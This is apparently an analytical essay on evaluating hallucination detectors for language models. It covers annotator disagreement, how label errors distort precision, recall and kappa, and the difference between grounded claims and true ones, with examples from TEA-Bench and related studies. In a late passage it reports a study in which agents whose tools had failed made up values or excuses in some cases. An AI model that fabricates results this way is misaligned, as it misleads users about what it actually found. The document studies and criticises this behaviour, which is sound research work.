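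The financial summaries have no answer key, so annotators had to compare each statement with the source text. Dollar amounts are easy to find, but annotators disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" should also count as an invented amount without a currency, a question about the categories rather than the facts. They were also often unsure about trend statements that closely paraphrased the source, such as that margins "remained stable".

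The annotators often disagreed about trends, so a shortage of positive labels does not explain the low kappa there. Li and Liu's counts are not fully consistent, but according to their error analysis, the annotators agreed on 95% of amounts with a currency, 84% of amounts without one and only 73% of trends. When annotators disagree about more than a quarter of the items, a detector's precision depends heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

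Unclear categories can also make a detector look worse than it is. Li and Liu's rule-based detector missed 34 of the 73 cases that both annotators had marked as invented amounts without a currency. In 32 of those 34 cases, the source contained no absolute amounts. The detector never flagged this category for such sources in the main results, while the annotators often did, so most of the misses probably occurred because the detector and the annotators applied different definitions.

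### One annotator per response in TEA-Bench

Some of the TEA-Bench annotators' judgments were easy, such as tracing a named café to a map search, which is like finding an invented dollar amount. Others were difficult, such as deciding whether vague advice relies on the user's surroundings, which is more like judging an unsupported trend. Annotators might therefore agree well on some responses and poorly on others, but agreement can't be measured because each response has only one human label.

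People who followed the detector's prompt did reach the same verdict as the detector on 85% of responses, which is good evidence that the detector usually follows its instructions. Sui and colleagues used the same prompt for both, which also avoided the mismatched definitions seen in the financial summaries.

But because the detector and the annotators share a prompt, the check can't test the prompt. For example, the prompt allows a model to call a park quiet when the map search returned only its name. The detector and a careful annotator would both accept this. A reader with a stricter standard for grounding would find more hallucinations than either of them, and the published scores would not show the difference.

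The lead researcher's feedback during training probably made the annotators' labels more consistent, but it may also have taught them the researcher's reading of borderline cases. Their agreement with the detector therefore doesn't show that people without this training would read the prompt the same way.

The check also can't separate the detector's mistakes from the annotators'. In the TEA-Dialog training set, tool results are on average about 29 times as long as the model's replies. An annotator who overlooked the line supporting a reply would label that reply as hallucinated. If the detector correctly classified it as grounded, the check would count a miss. Some of the 16 misses could have arisen this way, though the published scores don't show how many.

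One annotator may also have been stricter than the others. Sui and colleagues could check by calculating the detector's agreement with each annotator separately. With only 50 responses each, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so they would notice only a large difference. Even then, they could not be sure that strictness was the cause, because one annotator might have received harder responses.

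A second independent label for all 150 responses would be far more useful and would cost at most another $750. If the annotators agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the detector, the margin of error for the kappa between them would be about ±0.12. Relabelling only 50 responses would cost less but would widen the margin to about ±0.20.

Those extra labels would make the detector's kappa of 0.70 much easier to interpret. If the kappa between two people were also 0.70, the detector would agree with a person about as well as another person does, and improving the prompt might matter more than improving the detector. If the kappa between two people were 0.90, most of the disagreements would probably be detector errors.

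### When reviewers side with the detector

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people and the grading model disagreed on a quarter of the claims in one check. OpenAI inspected disagreements by hand, found that the grader "tends to correctly identify more factual errors than humans", and took this as a reason to trust it.

That is plausible, because a model with web access can check many details without fatigue. But the card doesn't report how many disagreements OpenAI inspected, how often the grader was right or whether the reviewers knew which verdict came from the grader. The grader could also find more real errors without being more accurate, if it raised more false alarms as well.

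Suppose people and a grader judge 100 claims and agree on 75, and reviewers side with the grader on 15 of the other 25. The grader is then right on at most 90 claims and people on at most 85. Both totals would be lower if people and the grader were both wrong on some of the 75 claims that nobody reviewed.

The 75% figure is also hard to interpret without the underlying counts. At the error rates OpenAI's grader measured on ordinary ChatGPT traffic, someone who approved every claim without reading it would agree with the grader 87% to 95% of the time, so a careful reader could agree with it less often than that.

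HalluHard has a smaller but clearer example of annotator error, in finding claims in an answer rather than judging them. Both postgraduates found the same 120 claims. The detector missed none of the claims that people found, and it extracted eight more than those 120. Fan and colleagues reviewed the extra eight and concluded that seven were valid claims that at least one annotator had overlooked. If they had treated the human list as complete, they would have counted seven correct extractions as errors.

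A review could also change the TEA-Bench scores. If reviewers sided with the detector on half of its 6 false flags and half of its 16 misses, precision would rise from 89% to 95% and recall from 76% to 87%. But reviewing only the disagreements cannot lower the scores, so reviewers should also reread some of the 128 responses on which the detector and the annotators agreed. They should do this without knowing the earlier verdicts or which responses were disputed.

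Alansari and colleagues avoided this bias in their second collection by choosing which labels to recheck without using the competing detectors. Two research assistants reviewed the material independently, and a subject expert settled unclear or disputed cases.

Other researchers leave disputed items out, which gives cleaner labels but tests the detector on an easier set. Li and Liu measured their detector's errors only where both annotators agreed. For trends, that removed 40 of 150 items, and the detector was right on 85 of the remaining 110, or 77%. Its accuracy on all 150 could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, depending on the correct labels for the 40 disputed items.

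### What a 5% label error does

Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses are hallucinated, and a detector flags exactly those 100. The annotators mislabel 5% of responses at random, so they reject 5 of the correct flags. Measured precision is then 95%, although true precision is 100%.

Measured recall falls much further, to 50%. The annotators also mislabel 95 of the 1,900 other responses as hallucinated, and the detector correctly leaves those unflagged. It therefore flags only 95 of the 190 responses they label as hallucinated. The table shows how the same detector would score at three levels of prevalence.

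| Measured score of a perfect detector | 45% hallucinated | 5% hallucinated | 1% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 94% | 50% | 16% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Share that annotators label as hallucinated | 45.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |

Annotator errors make balanced accuracy depend on prevalence, which it would not do if the labels were correct. When hallucinations are rare, most of the responses that annotators label as hallucinated are not, and a detector that correctly leaves them unflagged is scored as missing them. Kappa does not solve the problem, because the perfect detector in this example gets a kappa of only 0.26.

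An error rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. Two annotators who each independently mislabelled 5% of items would agree on 90.5% of them. The HalluHard annotators agreed on 92.5% of content labels, which would correspond to an error rate of about 4% each if all their disagreements were independent mistakes rather than differences in strictness.

For a detector that makes mistakes of its own, the effect of a random 5% label error on precision is:

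measured precision = 0.95 × true precision + 0.05 × (1 − true precision)

Measured precision therefore cannot exceed 95%, except through sampling error. If the TEA-Bench annotators had made such errors, the published precision of 89% would mean a true precision of about 94%, and nearly half of the six false flags would be the annotators' mistakes. Correcting the labels of unflagged responses in the same way would raise recall from 76% to about 81%.

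Mistakes that the annotators share with the detector instead make its precision look too high, as in Foody's simulations. Suppose 12 of the TEA-Bench detector's 57 flags were wrong, and the annotators made the same mistake on six of them. They would confirm 51 flags, as they did in the actual check, but the true precision would be only 79%.

A majority vote among several annotators would remove most independent errors, but not mistakes they all made because of the same instructions. If three people each made independent errors on 5% of responses, their majority vote would be wrong on only about 0.7%, and the limit on measured precision would rise from 95% to about 99%. To look for these shared mistakes, researchers could give a new group a plain definition of an ungrounded claim, without the detector's detailed rules, and compare the two sets of human labels.

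## Does a confirmed flag show that a claim was ungrounded, or that it was false?

Sui and colleagues conclude that their detector's flags largely correspond to "genuine ungrounded factual content". "Factual" here means that the content makes a claim about the world, not that the claim is true. The annotators confirmed a flag when they could not trace the claim to the user or to a tool, and they did not check whether it was true.

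"Hallucination" has two meanings, so readers may take the conclusion to mean more than it does. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), researchers first used the word for text that the input did not support, then widened it to include text that is factually wrong. A flag can be right by one meaning and wrong by the other, so a detector's precision on the same responses can depend on which meaning is used.

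### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a model tells someone sitting in a café, "Elm Park is close to you." There are four possibilities.

| Claim | What happened | Should the TEA-Bench detector flag it? | Should a fact-checker flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | A map search found the park, and it is there | No | No |
| Grounded and false | A map search found the park, but the map is old and the park is now a building site | No | Yes |
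| Ungrounded and true | The model never searched, but the park is there | Yes | No |
| Ungrounded and false | The model never searched, and there is no such park | Yes | Yes |

A false claim can also come from the user. If the user says the library closes at nine when it closes at six, a model that repeats the mistake passes the TEA-Bench check.

Tools can mislead a model even when they work as designed. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. An agent that reports 20 matches has repeated its source accurately, so a verifier that compares the answer with the output will accept it. The researchers gave three verifiers 30 similar wrong answers that misleading tool output appeared to support. The verifiers accepted all 30 with the original output and rejected all 30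 when the output included the missing information.

Wrong tool output can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *ToolGate* (2026) studied models that use tools to answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the model had the right answer before using a tool, but the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (14%). The same could happen in a dialogue if a model would have given a café's correct opening hours but a tool returned the wrong ones. The TEA-Bench detector would probably flag the correct hours and pass the wrong ones.

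An ungrounded claim can be useful if it is true. If a model recommends Brian Eno's album *Music for Airports* from memory, the user can play it. But the detector's prompt requires a source for anything the response names, so without a music search the detector counts the recommendation as a hallucination.

The TEA-Bench results are good evidence that models with tools make fewer unsourced claims, but they don't show how many fewer false claims the models make. The share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses that the detector flagged fell from 55% without tools to 17% with them. If a model recommended the same real parks in both settings and looked them up when it could, its flags would disappear even though its advice was no more accurate.

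### How often ungrounded claims are false

The distinction between ungrounded and false claims would hardly matter if nearly all ungrounded claims were false, as was roughly the case for early summarisation models. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people examine 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, four fifths of them written by models. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and information added from outside the article was wrong more than 90% of the time. An example of a correct addition is the year 2016 in a summary of an article about the London mayoral election that never gave the year.

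For *Know Your Audience* (2024), one of the researchers checked 120 generated summaries of scientific papers and found hallucinated content in 22. Three of the hallucinations were correct information that the papers did not contain. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such additions "factual hallucinations".

The correct share probably rises as models learn more. In the 2020 study, it was highest for models pretrained on large amounts of general text. But this training only helps with public facts. A model that hasn't been given the user's city has no basis for naming nearby places, so a café it names is more likely to be false than an album it recommends from its training data.

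It is unknown how many of the 51 confirmed flags in TEA-Bench concerned false claims. If nine in ten did, and the six unconfirmed flags all concerned true claims, then about 46 of the 57 flags (81%) concerned false claims. If only half did, under the same assumption, the number falls to about 26, fewer than half of all flags. The published precision of 89% is compatible with both cases.

### 900 answers labelled for correctness

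Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, tested what happens when a detector and the annotators use different meanings of "hallucination". Their paper, from October 2026, uses 300 general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) answered every question. The researchers compare two definitions:

- **Reference faithfulness:** an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
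- **Factual correctness:** an answer is hallucinated if it contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable detail in it, such as a name or date, is false.

The two definitions give different results when an answer adds a true claim that is not in the reference. For a question about which city the River Yarra flows through, the reference is just "Melbourne". A model answered correctly and added that Melbourne is the capital of the state of Victoria, which is a hallucination by the first definition but not by the second. If the model had added a false founding date instead, the answer would have been a hallucination by both.

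One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web when the reference was not enough, and found 401 hallucinated. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the kappa between the two was 0.81.

Seven language models then judged the answers. One prompt, the support prompt, defined a hallucination as any claim that contradicted the reference or was not supported by it. Another, the correctness prompt, distinguished claims that contradicted the reference from claims that were merely missing from it, and allowed true additions. The next table adds up the published errors over all 900 answers and gives the precision they imply, measured against the annotator's correctness labels.

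| Judge | False flags, support prompt | Misses, support prompt | Precision, support prompt | False flags, correctness prompt | Misses, correctness prompt | Precision, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 51% | 76 | 47 | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 60% | 58 | 66 | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 67% | 65 | 90 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 81% | 54 | 58 | 86% |
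| Gemma 2 9B | 181 | 61 | 65% | 51 | 136 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 48 | 56% | 95 | 122 | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 58% | 26 | 260 | 84% |

GPT-5.4's false flags fell the most. On the 300 answers from Llama, its false flags fell from 110 to 20, while its misses rose from 1 to 13. Its precision rose from 55% to 86%, and its kappa from 0.306 to 0.779. On the answers from Mistral, which tended to be longer, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of 300 with the support prompt, and its kappa was 0.02.

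GPT-5.4 may have followed its instructions. If the reference is one word, almost any full-sentence answer contains something the reference does not support, so many of the 381 "false" flags could be correct by the support prompt's definition. Valjakka and colleagues point out that these flags are errors only when judged by factual correctness. They leave a comparison with human labels for reference faithfulness to future work.

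Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less. On the Llama answers, its kappa rose from 0.712 to 0.764, and its false flags fell from 27 to 17. The researchers do not explain why the two models responded so differently to the support prompt. Claude may have relied on its own knowledge, against the prompt's instructions.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models grading answers rely on what they learned in training, even when it conflicts with the reference answer. When researchers swapped the reference answers for different ones, the models often failed to grade by the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the model had learned. A detector that works this way might not flag a mention of a real landmark that nobody had looked up, because the landmark was in its training data. If the TEA-Bench detector does this, a larger share of its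 flags mark false claims than its prompt alone would suggest.

The correctness prompt was also longer than the support prompt and included a decision tree, which could have helped the judges. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a long support prompt and a short correctness prompt, then had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. The table shows GPT-5-mini's kappa with the annotator for each prompt.

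| Definition in the prompt | Short prompt | Long prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The definition mattered far more than the prompt's length. With the wrong definition, the more detailed prompt added 51 false flags, which lowered agreement.

### Removing the added detail

Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether added detail caused the false flags. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted as correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core by deleting words, without adding or changing any. People then compared each answer with its shortened version and rejected two cuts that had lost the core answer. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

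GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the support prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Shortening removed the flag from 45 answers and added one to four. Both annotators had accepted all these answers, so every flag was a false positive by the correctness standard, and removing the extra detail eliminated more than half of them.

Added detail may also explain some of the remaining flags. The people who reviewed the cuts checked only whether the core answer was intact, not whether any extra material remained.

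### Why kappa needs the direction of the errors

Valjakka and colleagues report kappa together with the number of false flags, the number of misses and the bias (B in the formula that links kappa to PABAK), which is the detector's hallucination rate minus the annotators' rate. Kappa cannot replace the bias, because a detector that flags too many answers can have the same kappa as one that flags too few. The following table compares two ways of labelling the 300 Mistral answers. ROUGE-L, an older method, measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, and here it flags answers that share little.

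| Method | Kappa | False flags | Misses | Bias | Measured hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, support prompt | 0.389 | 72 | 19 | +17.7 points | 69% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.385 | 12 | 81 | −23.0 points | 28% |
| Human annotator | – | – | – | – | 51% |

The two methods look equally good by kappa alone, but one would put Mistral's hallucination rate at more than two thirds of its answers and the other at just over a quarter.

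Precision also may not show whether a detector mostly misses hallucinations or mostly raises false alarms. With the correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B has about the same precision as GPT-5-mini but misses four times as many hallucinated answers.

Bias can also be misleading, because false flags and misses can cancel out. With a third, more detailed correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 made 16 false flags and 16 misses on the 300 Gemma answers, so its bias was zero even though it was wrong about 32 of them.

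In TEA-Bench, misses outnumber false flags, whereas Valjakka and colleagues found the opposite with the support prompt. This does not mean that the TEA-Bench flags mostly concern false claims. Annotators who labelled only false claims would have rejected any flags on claims that were true but unsourced.

### What carries over to dialogue

In any check of a detector, precision depends on whether the annotators and the prompt use the same definition. Sui and colleagues used the same definition for both, so 89% is a fair estimate of the detector's precision for ungrounded claims. A team using the detector to count false claims could not rely on that figure.

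The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A short reference answer leaves out nearly everything true about a topic. A dialogue with tools may contain pages of search results, so a true detail is more likely to have a source. The TEA-Bench prompt also allows some unsourced description. Without tools, though, the model's only source is what the user has said, which may be as limited as a one-word reference. True but ungrounded claims could therefore be more common in the half of the benchmark without tools, at least for public facts such as album titles.

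Longer answers were harder to judge. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is somewhat reassuring for TEA-Bench, where models are told to keep each reply under 30 words. But dialogue replies are also hard to judge because of the earlier turns and tool results, which the short-answer study did not include.

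Some claims in a simulated dialogue cannot be true or false in the ordinary sense. TEA-Bench takes its locations from real maps, so a fact-checker could find out whether a park exists. But if a model says "your sister is still at work", a fact-checker cannot find out whether that is true, because the sister exists only in the story. The fact-checker can still find out whether anyone mentioned that she was at work.

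### Choosing between grounding and correctness

Grounding is a better target than truth when a system should state only what its sources support. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) sets such a rule for electricity networks, allowing a number in a report only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed verification. Otherwise the system should say that it has no result. The rule rightly excludes even correct guesses, because an engineer reading the report could not tell them from wrong ones.

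Some dialogue tests apply the same standard. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) tests models on FaithDial, where a model must answer from a given passage. The judge's prompt prohibits new facts from the model's own knowledge, with no exception for true ones.

Supporters of grounding can also argue that an unsourced claim is a sign of a bad habit even when it is true. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or made up a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Some of those values could have been right by chance, but users should not rely on an agent that behaves this way. The fabrication mostly occurred when nothing in the tool's output indicated a failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt reduced it by about 90%.

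Correctness matters more than grounding to someone who acts on the answer. If a model sends a person in distress to a park that closed last year, it doesn't help them that the model found the park on a map. Strict grounding can also make answers less useful. Maynez and colleagues argue that background knowledge can improve a summary, and that additions are acceptable if they are true. Valjakka and colleagues, who favour correctness in other settings, accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents.

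Grounding makes sense as TEA-Bench's criterion if the aim is to test whether models look things up before giving practical advice. It is weaker evidence of how often users would be misled, and at one point the benchmark does not separate ungrounded claims from false ones. After a flag, the simulated user's prompt describes the detail as "potentially incorrect or questionable" and attributes this doubt to the user's own knowledge or a quick check. If the model had named a real park from memory, a quick check would have confirmed it. The user could still reasonably ask how the model knows about the park, but would have no good reason to doubt that it exists. The prompt allows both reactions, so a true claim can lower a model's score for emotional support even when the detector has followed its rules correctly.

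Researchers can label whether a claim is grounded and whether it is true separately. *ParaAgent* (2026), which tests agents that use several tools at once, does not penalise an agent's faithfulness score for reporting a wrong tool result, but judges separately whether the agent delivered correct content. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels each claim about a place by its source and by whether it is correct. These labels distinguish a model that used its map data from one that ignored the data and happened to be right.

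Sui and colleagues could do the same with their existing sample by having annotators fact-check the 112 responses with factual content. This would be slower than tracing claims through a transcript, because the annotators would have to consult maps, weather records and event listings for the date of each scenario. They would also have to check grounded claims, since a claim that repeats a tool's error is grounded but false. The researchers could then calculate the precision of the 57 flags for false claims and compare it with the published 89%.
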